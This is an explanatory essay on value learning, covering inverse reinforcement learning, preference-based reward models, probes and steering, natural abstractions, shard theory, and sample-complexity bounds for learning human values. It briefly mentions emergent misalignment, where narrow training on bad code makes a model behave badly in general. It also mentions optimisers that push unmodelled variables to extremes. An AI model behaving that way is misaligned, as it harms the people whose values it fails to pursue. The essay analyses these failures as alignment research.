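# Low-dimensional structure in learned representations and value learning, with shard theory and natural abstractions

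## Value learning, learned representations and the argument that joins them

Value learning aims to have an AI system infer human values from data instead of relying on a hand-written specification. The data may be what people do, what they say, or which of two outcomes they choose. Value learning is part of AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people actually want. Some alignment researchers suspect that the task is easier than it looks, because capable learners describe the world with few variables and human values can be expressed in those same variables. A system that already has the variables would then need comparatively little further teaching.

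### Why nobody can write the list

A robot that tidies a house has to deal with preferences that differ from person to person. *Abstention-Aware Personalized Object Rearrangement via Uncertainty-Guided LLM Assistance* (Collin and Ayub, 2026) starts with the example of a mug on the worktop, which may be clutter to one person and normal to another. One resident keeps things in view because he forgets whatever he cannot see, while another displays the objects she loves and hides the rest. These household rules are unwritten, and some defy common sense. *EgoAsk* (2026) goes beyond where things go to include who owns each object, the social norms about handling other people's belongings, and the emotional value of particular items.

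The robot's owner could try to list everything they care about. The list would be long, but omissions are a bigger problem. In *The Value Learning Problem*, Soares (2015) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's observation that when a system optimises a quantity that depends on only some variables, it will often push the others to extreme values. A robot whose only goal is to maximise clear floor space would put the cat's bed, the stair gate and the half-finished jigsaw in the cupboard. The owner can forbid each of these as it happens, but Soares argues that such patches leave the underlying goal unchanged, and the system pursues it by the nearest method that is still allowed.

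Soares proposes an indirect approach instead. Nobody can write a formal criterion for recognising a cat in a video, yet people train recognisers from labelled examples, and value learning would train a system to classify outcomes in the same way. He warns that a system clever enough to work out what its operators intended won't necessarily act on it, so its designers have to make it pursue the values as well as learn them.

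De Font-Reaulx (2025) points out in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* that people care about much more than their actions can show. A value learner must therefore predict the rest from a limited sample. A household robot may watch where its owner puts the mugs for a month and never see what she would save first from a flood. Its actions in a flood would depend on the structure it had assumed her values to have.

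### Rewards, behaviour and comparisons

Much of the technical work represents what someone wants as a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each state or outcome. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer supplies the reward function, and the system learns by trial and error a policy (a way of choosing actions) that collects as much reward as possible. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell formulated in 2000, instead infers a reward function from the behaviour of an agent assumed to pursue it. Jordan Alexander illustrates the appeal with driving in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*. A designer writing the reward by hand would have to list every relevant behaviour and decide exactly how much more pedestrians matter than stop signs. IRL estimates those weights from recordings of people driving.

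To keep the estimation manageable, IRL often treats the reward as a weighted sum of features:

$$R(s) = w_1\,\phi_1(s) + w_2\,\phi_2(s) + \dots + w_k\,\phi_k(s)$$

Here $s$ is a state, each $\phi_i$ measures one aspect of it, and each $w_i$ is the positive or negative weight given to that aspect. For a car, one feature might be average speed; for the robot, it might be the number of objects on the floor, or the number of things it has moved without permission. The number $k$ is the feature dimension. Once someone has fixed the features, the learner only has to find the $k$ weights. The known bounds on how many demonstrations it needs grow with $k$, so it matters whether human values need ten features or ten thousand.

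More data does not resolve every ambiguity. For example, a reward function that gives zero to everything makes all behaviour equally good, so it fits any set of recordings. This is a problem of identifiability, which is whether any amount of data can single out one answer.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) describes imitation learning as recovering the expert's behaviour directly. IRL instead infers a reward function, which can also be applied to situations the expert didn't demonstrate. If its owner buys a teapot, for example, a robot with a reward function can use it to choose where the teapot goes, while a robot that imitates has only learned which hook a particular mug goes on.

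Both methods need somebody to demonstrate the task, but people can often recognise a good result that they could not produce. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) therefore showed people pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, of a simulated robot or a computer game, and asked which clip was better. One network learned a reward function from the answers while the system trained to maximise the predicted reward. With about an hour of human feedback, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip, a task for which it was unclear how to write the reward by hand. Across the experiments, people gave feedback on less than 1% of the system's interactions with its environment.

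The step from choices to numbers uses a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that each option has a hidden score $r$, and that a person prefers option $A$ to option $B$ with probability

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

For a video clip, $r(A)$ is the sum of the rewards at each moment of the clip. Two options with equal scores give even odds. A lead of 1 gives the better option a 73% chance of winning the comparison, and a lead of 3 gives it 95%. Christiano and colleagues liken this to the Elo ratings of chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. To fit the scores, the training procedure makes the choices people actually made as probable as it can, by minimising

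$$L = -\sum_i \log \sigma\big(r(A_i) - r(B_i)\big),$$

where $A_i$ is the option that the person preferred in comparison $i$ and $B_i$ the one they passed over. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) identifies this as logistic regression on differences in reward. Only differences enter, so adding the same constant to every score changes no prediction, and a single score has no meaning apart from the others. The formula also idealises the judge, whose chance of a mistake falls towards zero as the gap widens. Real raters slip at a roughly constant rate even on obvious pairs, and Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming a 10% chance that any given answer was random.

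This recipe, now known as reinforcement learning from human feedback, has become a standard way to train language models. In early IRL a person chose the features, but here a network learns them. In the linear version that Sun and van der Schaar set out, the reward for a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the same weighted sum as before, $w^\top\phi(x,y)$, but $\phi(x,y)$ is now a list of numbers that a pre-trained language model computes for that text. How many features a statement of human values would need therefore depends partly on what happens inside networks.

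### Activations, directions, probes and steering

A neural network processes its input in layers. In a simple network, each layer takes in a list of numbers, combines them using weights set during training, applies a simple nonlinear function and outputs a new list. The numbers a layer outputs for a given input are its activations. They form a vector $h$ with $d$ entries, or a point in $d$-dimensional space, and this vector is the network's representation of the input. In large language models, $d$ is several thousand.

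A direction is a single vector $v$ in that space. The product $v^\top h$ (multiply the two vectors entry by entry and add the results) measures how far the activations extend along it. Suppose that in the robot's network this number is high when the camera shows a wine glass or an eggshell and low when it shows a saucepan. Researchers would then say, provisionally, that $v$ represents fragility. A subspace is the span of a few vectors, meaning every point one can reach by adding multiples of them. An object's position in a room takes three independent numbers to describe, so representing it would need a three-dimensional subspace. The linear reward $w^\top\phi(x,y)$ measures how far a language model's activations extend along the single direction $w$.

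Researchers find such directions with probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict a property from a network's activations. To train a probe, they run the network on inputs with known labels (fragile or not fragile), record $h$ for each, and fit a vector $w$ and a constant $b$ so that $\sigma(w^\top h + b)$ predicts the label. They keep the network's own weights fixed and test the probe on inputs they did not use to fit it. Accurate predictions on those inputs show that the activations contain information about the property, but not that the network uses it.

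Steering gets at the second matter by intervening. The experimenter adds a multiple of a vector to the activations while the network runs,

$$h' = h + \alpha v,$$

and observes what changes in the output as the strength $\alpha$ varies. If the robot starts to carry a steel saucepan slowly and with both hands when the experimenter adds the fragility direction, then the direction influences behaviour and does more than accompany it.

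### The argument in five premises

The argument that joins value learning to learned representations depends on the difference between a model containing human values and someone being able to locate them in it. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, drew this distinction in his 2020 essay *Alignment By Default*. A simulation that tracked every molecule of a group of people would predict everything they do, so it would contain their values in the same way the people do. But nobody could use it to tell a machine what to aim at without an embedding, a specification of where in the model the values lie. Similarly, nobody could pick out the trees in a molecule-by-molecule model of a forest without knowing what to look for. Wentworth counts an embedding as simple when it amounts to something like the activation of one neuron or one direction in activation space.

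If trained networks represent human values in that form, much of the learning is done before anyone collects any preferences. The remaining task is to supply a pointer, which is whatever links a system's goal to one concept in its own model of the world. *Convergence of abstractions* concludes that, given a world model with an accurate enough representation of human values, designers could build a relatively simple optimiser around that model with the representation as its target. It also calls this far from a sufficient plan for building safe superintelligence.

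Spelled out, the argument needs five premises.

1. Capable learners summarise the world in few variables. "Few" means few beside the detail of the world itself. The robot cannot track the atoms of a mug, and to handle it well it may need little more than where the mug is, whether it is full and whose it is.

2. Different learners, humans included, arrive at similar variables. A robot could have a compact description of the kitchen that cut across every category its owner uses. It might predict the kitchen perfectly well, and her instructions would still have nothing in it to refer to.

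3. Those variables suffice to state human values, and researchers can locate the values among them. This makes two demands. The owner's wishes must concern things like mugs, ownership and annoyance, for which the model has variables, and somebody must be able to find the part of the model that encodes what she wants, as opposed to what she does or says or what a visitor would approve of.

4. What then remains to specify is small enough to learn from feasible data. Perhaps it is a choice among candidate concepts, or a set of weights on a modest number of features. "Feasible" means an amount of demonstration or comparison that people could really provide.

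5. The located structure keeps its meaning when a system relies on it. A direction may track the owner's satisfaction across every ordinary household scene. Once the robot starts to search for actions that score highly along it, the search may reach scenes of a kind that no one used to find the direction, and the reading has to remain right there too. It also has to survive changes in the system's ontology, the set of variables in which the system describes the world. Soares gives the example of a machine with the goal of producing diamond, whose programmers define diamond by carbon atoms, each bonded to four others. The machine then adopts a nuclear model of physics with protons, neutrons and electrons in it and no basic atoms. It may find no carbon anywhere in its new model, and become indifferent between almost all the outcomes it can foresee.

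If all five premises hold, a capable system can acquire human values from a modest amount of data and a correct pointer. The argument needs all five. A robot might share all its owner's concepts, as premises 1 and 2 require, without anyone being able to find her values among them. Even if someone found them, the first hard search for a high score might break the connection to them.

Two research programmes bear on these premises. Wentworth began the first, on natural abstractions, which concerns premises 1 and 2. In *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis*, Wentworth (2021) proposed that a low-dimensional summary usually holds all the information about a system that is relevant far away from it, and that many kinds of learner converge on roughly the summaries humans use. Later theorems concern natural latents. A natural latent is a variable that makes the parts of a system independent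 once its value is known, and that can be worked out from the parts even when some are missing. The theorems give conditions under which two learners' variables must correspond.

Quintin Pope and Alex Turner began shard theory in 2022 by proposing that human values are shards, meaning learned influences on decisions that past reinforcement has strengthened and that are active in some contexts. *The Shard Theory of Human Values*, from the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, summarises the proposal. The theory bears mainly on premises 3 and 5 because it describes how reinforcement attaches motivation to concepts a learner already has. It therefore also describes what someone looking for values inside a system should expect to find, and how those values might behave in new situations.

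## What it would mean for human values to be low-dimensional

People who call human values low-dimensional are counting different things. Some count the features in a reward function, and others count the directions in a network's activations. The term can also refer to the number of bits in a description, or to the number of factors that separate one person's survey answers from another's. One of these counts can be small while the others are large, so evidence that one is small may not be evidence about the others.

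### Four things to count

In one sense, values are low-dimensional if the reward is a weighted sum $R = w^\top\phi$ of a small number $k$ of features. But a designer who is free to choose the feature can write any reward function with $k = 1$ by setting $\phi_1 = R$ and $w_1 = 1$. A robot whose only feature is "how pleased the owner would be with this room" has a single weight to learn but no way to compute the feature. Calling values low-dimensional in this sense is therefore informative only if the features are fixed beforehand and the learner can already compute them.

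The claim that values occupy a small subspace of activations is about a network, and it holds if a few of the thousands of available directions are enough to predict which things the network treats as good and which as bad. *Uncovering Latent Human Wellbeing in LLM Embeddings* (2023) applies principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which data vary most, to language models' representations of text, to test whether a few such directions hold enough information to classify examples by human wellbeing. Values that occupy a small subspace can still depend on a great many features. A network that compares outcomes may compute one number for each, however many considerations go into it, just as a supermarket till shows one total that depends on the prices of thousands of products.

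Description length is the number of bits needed to specify the values to a receiver with stated background knowledge. It can be short even when the feature dimension is large. "Put every object back where it was this morning" is nine words long, but if the robot has one feature for each of 1,000 objects, measuring how far that object has moved, a learner that did not know the rule would have to estimate 1,000 weights, all equal. A short description also does not guarantee a direction in activation space. "Leave an even number of cups on the shelf" is easy to write down, but a network that has never had to count cups may have no direction that tracks it.

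Factors of variation belong to the study of populations. Suppose researchers put $p$ questions to many people, and write person $i$'s answers as

$$x_i = \mu + z_{i1}u_1 + \dots + z_{im}u_m + \varepsilon_i.$$

Here $\mu$ is the list of average answers, each $u_j$ is a pattern in which answers rise and fall together, $z_{ij}$ is the person's score on that pattern, and $\varepsilon_i$ is the remainder. Values have few factors if the remainder is small even when $m$ is small. Suppose people answer 100 questions about household robots. They all give the same answers to 90 of them, including that a robot should not scald the baby, and their answers to the other ten depend only on how much they like to have things on display. One factor then explains 100% of the variance. A newcomer who knew only that factor would not know that people want the baby kept safe from scalding, because the 90 agreed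 answers are all in $\mu$.

### One direction for an elephant

An exchange on the forum LessWrong shows how easily people can mistake a small subspace for a short description. In January 2026 the software engineer Gunnar Zarncke argued in *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck* that human values can be learned only if they are low-dimensional. A commenter offered further evidence from emergent misalignment, in which training a language model on a narrow task, such as writing bad code, makes it behave badly in general. One or a few directions often control this effect, and the commenter inferred that a model's understanding of morality depends on an extremely small subspace.

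Another commenter objected that the direction only shows how the model rates things on a scale of goodness it already has. A model probably also has just one direction, or very few, for "elephant". Suppose the reading along that direction is 0.9 for a sentence about a circus and 0.02 for one about a kitchen. If someone sent the 0.9 as a 16-bit number to an alien who had never heard of elephants, the alien would learn nothing about trunks or herds. Sending the direction itself wouldn't help either. In a network with 4,096 activations in a layer, the direction is a list of 4,096 numbers, about 8 kilobytes, and each number refers to an activation in a network the alien doesn't have. The commenter concluded that the number of directions is the wrong dimension to use for predicting how many examples a mind needs to learn about elephants or goodness.

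The first commenter conceded the point and tried to say where the content is. When a network's activations move by an amount $\alpha$ along a direction $v$, the input to the next layer changes by $\alpha W v$, where $W$ is that layer's weight matrix. Rotating the coordinates so that $v$ lies along an axis makes $Wv$ a single column of the matrix. That column contains the weights that connect "good" to everything else the next layer computes, and later layers have similar weights. On this account, the model's conception of goodness consists of those connections. A model with 8 billion 8-bit weights takes up 8 gigabytes, so some decent approximation of goodness fits into 8 gigabytes or less.

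The 8 gigabytes are a valid upper bound but a loose one, because they also encode French grammar and the rules of cricket. The commenter wants to know what fraction of the weights deals with any one concept, but that fraction may not be well defined. A connection from "good" to "promise" is of little use to a receiver who has no concept of a promise, so explaining goodness to the alien also requires explaining promises and much else. A receiver that already has those concepts could need very little additional information.

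The elephant example therefore weakens the argument for easy value learning less than it may seem to. The argument requires only that goodness take little information to specify to a system that already knows a great deal about people, not that it be simple for an alien, and a single direction would take very little. But the example does show that the direction isn't evidence that the system's concept is the right one, or that a system without the concept could learn it from a few examples.

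The first commenter also guessed that if people ranked possible actions by goodness, fewer than ten principal components might explain most of the variance. The first would be a general component of good and bad, followed by subtler, sometimes opposing ones. The commenter called this analysis imaginary.

### The genetic bottleneck

Zarncke argues that if a person's behaviour served a reward vector $r$ with a large number of entries, $n$, inferring them all from behaviour would take an unreasonable number of demonstrations. He proposes that evolution has restricted human motivation to a few channels, so that behaviour is driven by a projection of $r$ onto a vector $s$ with only $k$ entries. He estimates that a $k$ of 10 instead of 1,000 cuts the number of demonstrations needed by a factor of about 200.

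He expects narrow channels because evolution works by small genetic changes, and a small change has to be able to alter behaviour locally. If an animal's fondness for salt were spread over millions of learned connections, it would be hard to see how one mutation could increase it slightly without changing the animal's other behaviour.

Alex Turner's *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome* gives a related reason. Engineers specify a trained network indirectly, by choosing its training algorithm and data, which doesn't let them tell when the network is representing trees. The genome specifies an adult brain in much the same way. Turner infers that the genome cannot directly wire up a circuit that fires when the person thinks about death or helping a friend, because those concepts form during life.

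Genes do influence what people want, however, so inherited circuitry must connect to learned thoughts somehow. Zarncke has in mind the model of Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who draws on neuroscience. In *Two subsystems*, part of his series on brain-like AI, Byrnes divides the brain into a Learning Subsystem and a Steering Subsystem. The Learning Subsystem makes up more than 90% of the brain by volume and includes the cortex and the cerebellum. Its outputs are random garbage early in life and become useful only through learning. The Steering Subsystem, mainly the brainstem and hypothalamus, is largely hardwired. As Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* summarises it, the steering part sets the goals and reward signals that shape what the learning part learns.

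Byrnes calls the narrow channel the scorecard. *Big picture of motivation* describes it as a way to turn any thought or plan into a standard form that hardwired circuits can read. The Steering Subsystem combines the scorecard with other information, such as pain and metabolic state. It then rates the thought as good or bad overall, releases hormones, issues motor commands and sends back signals that train the learning part. If the scorecard has few entries, the genome needs to standardise only those.

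Compression could even be an advantage. A genome is too small to list every connection in a brain, and *Encoding Innate Ability Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2023) hypothesizes that forcing a network's weights through such a small code would, under some conditions, extract the most useful features of the wiring. But this hypothesis is about abilities an animal has at birth and does not directly address how many things an animal wants.

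Brain anatomy seems to count against a small $k$. *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (Chen and Macosko, 2026), a review that has not yet been peer-reviewed, uses the same division into learning and steering but reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, describing the steering part as a high-dimensional reward function. Chen and Macosko compare this part to the code a company writes to handle tax rules, where each special case needs its own entry. Recent atlases of the mouse brain show thousands of molecularly distinct groups of cells, with the greatest variety of neurons in deep regions such as the hypothalamus and brainstem. The cortex has far more neurons but repeats a smaller set of types. In rodents, researchers have triggered thirst, itch, nausea and even the experience of social isolation by stimulating specific groups of cells.

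The number of reward channels can't be inferred from the number of cell types, because many types serve reflexes such as swallowing, which has to coordinate dozens of muscles with breathing. Chen and Macosko also describe the steering system as translating many pressures into a common currency of pleasure, pain and drive, so its output could be narrow even if the calculation behind it is very complicated. Zarncke himself notes that Byrnes talks of thousands of lines of pseudocode in the steering system. There could therefore be few reward channels, but the cell atlases are not evidence that there are. Natural selection doesn't by itself cap the number of channels either, because a gene can spread if its own advantage is large enough, however many other genes are spreading at the same time.

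A deeper objection, also from the comments on Zarncke's post, grants him the narrow channel. What a mind ends up valuing depends on its experience as well as on its rewards. Written as description lengths, and leaving out constants,

$$L(\text{values}) \;\le\; L(\text{reward function}) + L(\text{learning algorithm}) + L(\text{experience}).$$

The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs, at two bits each, so a person inherits at most about 750 megabytes of genetic information. Years of sight, sound and conversation provide vastly more information. A short reward function therefore puts no useful limit on how complex a person's values can be. Two sisters with identical reward circuits could grow up in different towns, and one might come to care about chess openings while the other cares about keeping her grandmother's teapot on display.

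The same commenter doubts that the genetic bottleneck explains whatever simplicity human values have, because any effective learning algorithm needs a strong bias towards simple solutions to avoid getting stuck before it finds good ones. That bias would tend to simplify values with or without a small genome. The commenter estimates that human values are not particularly simple, but not so complex that they use up all the brain's spare capacity. However, simple physical laws generated all of a person's experience, so a receiver with unlimited computation could in principle work out the person's values from a very short message. Description length is therefore of practical interest only when the receiver's computation is limited.

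The objection seems right, and it leaves Zarncke with a narrower claim. A few channels may carry the innate part of human motivation, though not the teapot, and knowing what they are would help anyone trying to infer that part. He also suggests that lossy compression would make human values inconsistent, so their inconsistency might be a good sign for learning them. A commenter pointed out that coherent, explicit and stable values could be simple too. Zarncke describes his conclusion as a claim about the architecture of evolved agents. AI systems don't face that evolutionary pressure, and he thinks the values of a system without such a bottleneck may be strictly harder to infer than a human's.

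### Value as complex and fragile

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that human values are both complex and fragile. They are complex in that they take a long description, because people care about many things and no short principle generates them all. Fragility, the subject of his essay *Value is Fragile* (2009), concerns what happens when a powerful system pursues a description of those values with something missing. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in his essay series on otherness and control in the age of AI, quotes Yudkowsky's view that there is more than one dimension of value whose loss alone would make the future worthless. Yudkowsky's examples include boredom, without which a civilisation might find one excellent experience and replay it for ever. People who no longer wanted contact with reality might spend their lives inside pleasant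 simulations.

Values can be fragile without being complex. Yudkowsky also imagines an exact specification of worthwhile happiness that is only 1,000 bytes long, less than a page of text, and expects the value produced to fall rapidly as the specification is altered. A reward function with five features could be just as brittle if the learner wrongly set one weight to zero, and the same thing would happen to that feature as to the cat's bed. A small $k$ makes the weights easier to learn, but it doesn't make omitting a feature any safer.

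Carlsmith thinks the best candidate for an argument behind the examples is what alignment researchers call extremal Goodhart. Two similar measures may agree on familiar outcomes but diverge under stronger optimization, and the outcome that scores highest on the slightly wrong measure may then be no better than a random one by the right measure. He does not think this shows that every error is fatal. He thinks the argument needs to say more about when and why the measures diverge, and he cites Katja Grace's observation that Yudkowsky's cases are rather specific kinds of "slightly different".

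The argument may also prove too much. Some of Carlsmith's friends think it would be fine to repeat the best experience for ever, or to live in a simulation. If any difference in values is ruinous under strong optimisation, then many people's values are ruinous by other people's standards, and nothing in the argument as usually stated exempts them. Most people might converge if they reflected for long enough, but Carlsmith calls this a convenient hypothesis that nobody has yet defended. He still believes that plenty of humans would do much better with the future than a random optimiser, which suggests that some differences are not ruinous. How much actual people's values differ is partly an empirical question.

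### What surveys of values measure

Psychologists and political scientists have studied those differences for decades. For *Universals in the Content and Structure of Values* (1992), Shalom Schwartz asked people in 20 countries, mostly teachers and students, to rate 56 values as guiding principles in their lives. He then mapped the values, placing two close together if people who rated one highly tended to rate the other highly too. The values fell into ten groups arranged roughly in a circle. Neighbouring groups, such as power and achievement, go together, while groups on opposite sides conflict. One axis contrasts openness to change with conservation (security, conformity and tradition), and the other contrasts self-enhancement with self-transcendence, which covers concern for other people and for nature.

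Schwartz's result doesn't include a figure for variance explained. His technique, smallest space analysis, produces a map that preserves the rank order of the correlations as closely as possible, along with a measure of how badly the map fits. The researcher chooses how many dimensions the map has. The circle is good evidence that people's priorities trade off in similar ways in many countries, but it does not show that two numbers are enough to recover a person's ratings of 56 values.

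*Modernization, Cultural Change, and Democracy* (2005), by Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel, compares whole societies on ten indicators from the World Values Survey, including the importance of God, national pride, trust in other people, and attitudes to abortion and homosexuality. Two dimensions explained about 70% of the variance between countries. One runs from traditional to secular-rational values, and the other from an emphasis on survival to an emphasis on self-expression.

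That figure is impressive for national averages, but averaging removes the disagreements within each country, and the same answers correlate much less strongly across individuals. The researchers also began with ten indicators, chosen because they represented broader themes. Reducing ten numbers to two is a much smaller compression than reducing everything a person cares about to two.

Even a perfect factor analysis would leave out whatever everyone shares, because it works on departures from the average, and people's values have a great deal in common. In *Value Hierarchies Across Cultures* (2001), Schwartz and Anat Bardi found that people in very different countries rank the ten groups of values similarly, with benevolence at or near the top and power near the bottom. Agreement must be even wider on matters no survey asks about, such as wanting to avoid being burned. These matters contribute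 almost nothing to the variance, but by Yudkowsky's argument they are among the most dangerous things to omit.

Variance can also be a poor measure of how much a component matters inside a network. Zarncke quotes *Alignment is Localized*, a study of how preference training changes a language model, which found that four components explaining only about 15% of the total variance reproduced nearly the whole effect of the training. Keeping enough components to explain most of the variance would have meant keeping many that hardly mattered to that effect.

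The survey factors could still reduce how much a household robot has to ask its new owner. If it started with an accurate $\mu$, learned from text or from other homes, it might need only a few questions to find where she falls on the main patterns of disagreement. It could then guess a good deal about her, though it would still have to ask about the teapot.

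## How many examples it takes to learn values

*Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck* estimates that learning with ten features takes about 200 times fewer demonstrations than learning with a thousand features. The estimate comes from a theorem that Abbeel and Ng (2004) proved in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The theorem applies to a learner that watches an expert, has the right list of features, and must do about as well as the expert without knowing the features' weights.

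### Doing as well as the expert

In their setting the reward is the weighted sum $R(s) = w^\top\phi(s)$ of $k$ known features. Each feature lies between 0 and 1, and the absolute values of the weights add up to at most 1, so every reward lies between -1 and 1. A discount factor $\gamma$ below 1 multiplies the reward at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$, so later rewards count for less. A learner with $\gamma = 0.9$ looks about 10 steps ahead, and one with $\gamma = 0.99$ looks about 100.

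Because the reward is linear, the weights can come out of the sum. The value of a policy $\pi$ is

$$V(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\, w^\top\phi(s_t)\Big] = w^\top\mu(\pi), \qquad \mu(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\phi(s_t)\Big].$$

Abbeel and Ng call $\mu(\pi)$ the feature expectations. It is a list of $k$ totals, one for how much of each feature the policy collects on average. For a household robot the list might contain so much clear floor, so many breakages and so many things moved without permission. Two policies with the same totals earn the same reward whatever the weights are. If the robot's totals lie within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the expert's totals $\mu_E$, then

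$$|V(\pi) - V(\pi_E)| = |w^\top(\mu(\pi) - \mu_E)| \le \|w\|_2\,\|\mu(\pi)-\mu_E\|_2 \le \varepsilon.$$

The robot therefore only has to break as little as its owner does and leave about as much clutter, so it doesn't need to learn which of the two she minds more.

To find such a policy, the algorithm looks for the weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin. It then uses ordinary reinforcement learning to find the best policy for those weights, adds it to the collection and repeats. It stops when the widest margin is $\varepsilon$ or less. Choosing randomly among the collected policies, with the right probabilities, then gives totals close to the expert's.

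Abbeel and Ng point out that the algorithm may not recover the expert's weights, since many reward functions fit the same behaviour. The guarantee also covers only performance in the environment where the expert gave the demonstrations. A robot that matches its owner's totals in her kitchen is not guaranteed to do so when she moves to a new flat. The number of demonstrations required is therefore the number needed to match her performance in one environment, which is less than learning her values.

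### Where the 20 billion comes from

The learner has to estimate the expert's totals by averaging over $m$ demonstrations. Abbeel and Ng's second theorem states that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the learner comes within $\varepsilon$ of the expert's performance if

$$m \ge \frac{2k}{(\varepsilon(1-\gamma))^2}\,\ln\frac{2k}{\delta}.$$

Zarncke sets $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$. With a thousand features and $\gamma = 0.99$, the formula gives about 21 billion demonstrations. He concludes that we are doomed if complex values take at least 20 billion samples to learn.

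The theorem gives a number of examples that is enough, but it doesn't show that fewer would fail, so it doesn't support the words "at least". Showing that high-dimensional values take many examples to learn would require a lower bound, which is a proof that with fewer examples every possible method fails on some reward function.

Abbeel and Ng's experiments needed far fewer demonstrations. In one, the expert moved around a 128-by-128 grid in which 30% of actions failed and produced a random move. They divided the grid into 64 square regions, gave the learner one feature for each, and put rewards in roughly a tenth of them. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and Zarncke's other settings, the theorem's guarantee requires about a billion demonstrations, but the learner came close to the expert's performance after a few.

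In the other experiment, one of the researchers drove a simulated car for two minutes in each of five styles, and the learner had 15 features covering lanes and the distance to the nearest car. The "nice" driver never hit anything and spent 60% of the time in the right-hand lane, as did the policy learned from that drive. After a "nasty" demonstration in which the driver aimed at other cars, the learned weight on collisions was positive. These results are less clean than the grid's because there was no true reward to score them against. The system also got a little help from human judgement, since a researcher picked one policy for each style from 30 rounds of the algorithm.

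### Why a thousand features may cost little more than ten

Most of the gap between ten features and a thousand comes from one step in the proof. The proof begins with Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of $m$ independent measurements is likely to stray from the true mean. Multiplying each total by $1-\gamma$ scales it to lie between 0 and 1. The chance that the estimate of one scaled total is off by more than $\tau$ is then at most $2e^{-2\tau^2 m}$, and the chance that any of the $k$ estimates is off by that much is at most $2k\,e^{-2\tau^2 m}$. Setting this equal to $\delta$ gives

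$$m = \frac{1}{2\tau^2}\ln\frac{2k}{\delta}.$$

So far $k$ appears only inside the logarithm, which rises from 6.0 to 10.6 as $k$ goes from 10 to 1,000. But the proof also requires the Euclidean distance between the two lists of totals to be small. If each of the $k$ totals is off by $\eta$, that distance is $\sqrt{k}\,\eta$, so Abbeel and Ng require each total to be $\sqrt{k}$ times more accurate. The number of demonstrations $m$ grows with the inverse square of the error, so this requirement multiplies $m$ by $k$.

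Their own assumption about the weights makes this precaution unnecessary. If the absolute weights add up to at most 1, then

$$|w^\top(\hat\mu - \mu)| \le \|w\|_1\,\max_i|\hat\mu_i - \mu_i| \le \max_i|\hat\mu_i - \mu_i|,$$

and the error in the policy's value cannot exceed the largest error in any one total. It's enough to estimate each total well.

Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, obtained a bound without the factor $k$. Their theorem needs only

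$$m \ge \frac{2}{(\varepsilon'(1-\gamma))^2}\,\ln\frac{2k}{\delta},$$

where $\varepsilon'$ is at most $\varepsilon/3$, and smaller if the learner's other calculations are inexact. They present a new algorithm, but after an exchange with Abbeel they believed that this part of the analysis also covers the older one. With $\varepsilon' = \varepsilon/3$ and Zarncke's settings, the two bounds compare as follows.

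| Bound | $\gamma$ | $k = 10$ | $k = 1{,}000$ | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abbeel and Ng | 0.9 | 1.2 million | 212 million | 177 |
| Abbeel and Ng | 0.99 | 120 million | 21 billion | 177 |
| Syed and Schapire | 0.9 | 1.1 million | 1.9 million | 1.8 |
| Syed and Schapire | 0.99 | 108 million | 191 million | 1.8 |

Syed and Schapire assume that no weight is negative, whereas Abbeel and Ng allow either sign. To cover all the reward functions that Abbeel and Ng allow, a designer can list each feature twice, once with its sign reversed, and add a feature that is always zero. This raises the figures for $\gamma = 0.9$ only to 1.2 million and 2.0 million.

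The choice of $\varepsilon$ accounts for much of the remaining millions. Zarncke describes 0.1 as a 10% tolerance, but $\varepsilon$ is an absolute amount, and the total reward can reach $1/(1-\gamma)$. When $\gamma = 0.99$, that maximum is 100, so the learner has to come within a thousandth of it. If the tolerance is instead 10% of the maximum, then $\varepsilon(1-\gamma) = 0.1$ for every $\gamma$, and Syed and Schapire's bound falls to about 11,000 demonstrations for ten features and 19,000 for a thousand. An owner who tidied the kitchen once a day would still need 52 years to provide 19,000, but that number is about a million times smaller than 21 billion, and it is only an upper bound.

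The factor $k$ returns if the squares of the weights must sum to at most 1, so that $\|w\|_2 \le 1$. A thousand equal weights can then be as large as 0.032 each and add up to almost 32, so small errors in a thousand totals can add up to a large error in value. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Frank-Wolfe*, Zahavy, Cohen and colleagues (2020) attribute a similar difference in computing time to the same choice. Abbeel and Ng's guarantee on the number of rounds their algorithm needs grows roughly in proportion to $k$, while Syed and Schapire's grows with the logarithm of $k$, because the two analyses measure distance differently.

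The right limit for a person depends on whether her total concern can grow with the number of things she cares about. Under the first limit, her total concern is fixed. If she cares about a thousand things instead of ten, each matters less on average, and so does a mistake about it. Under the second, someone who cares about more things can have more at stake in total, so a fixed $\varepsilon$ is stricter relative to what she could gain or lose. Yudkowsky's claim that the loss of a single dimension can make the future worthless fits neither limit well. With a thousand features and a fixed total, dropping a typical feature loses about a thousandth of the greatest possible reward, but he thinks it can lose everything. If he is right, a weighted sum with small weights is the wrong model of human values, and bounds that assume one make value learning look safer than it is.

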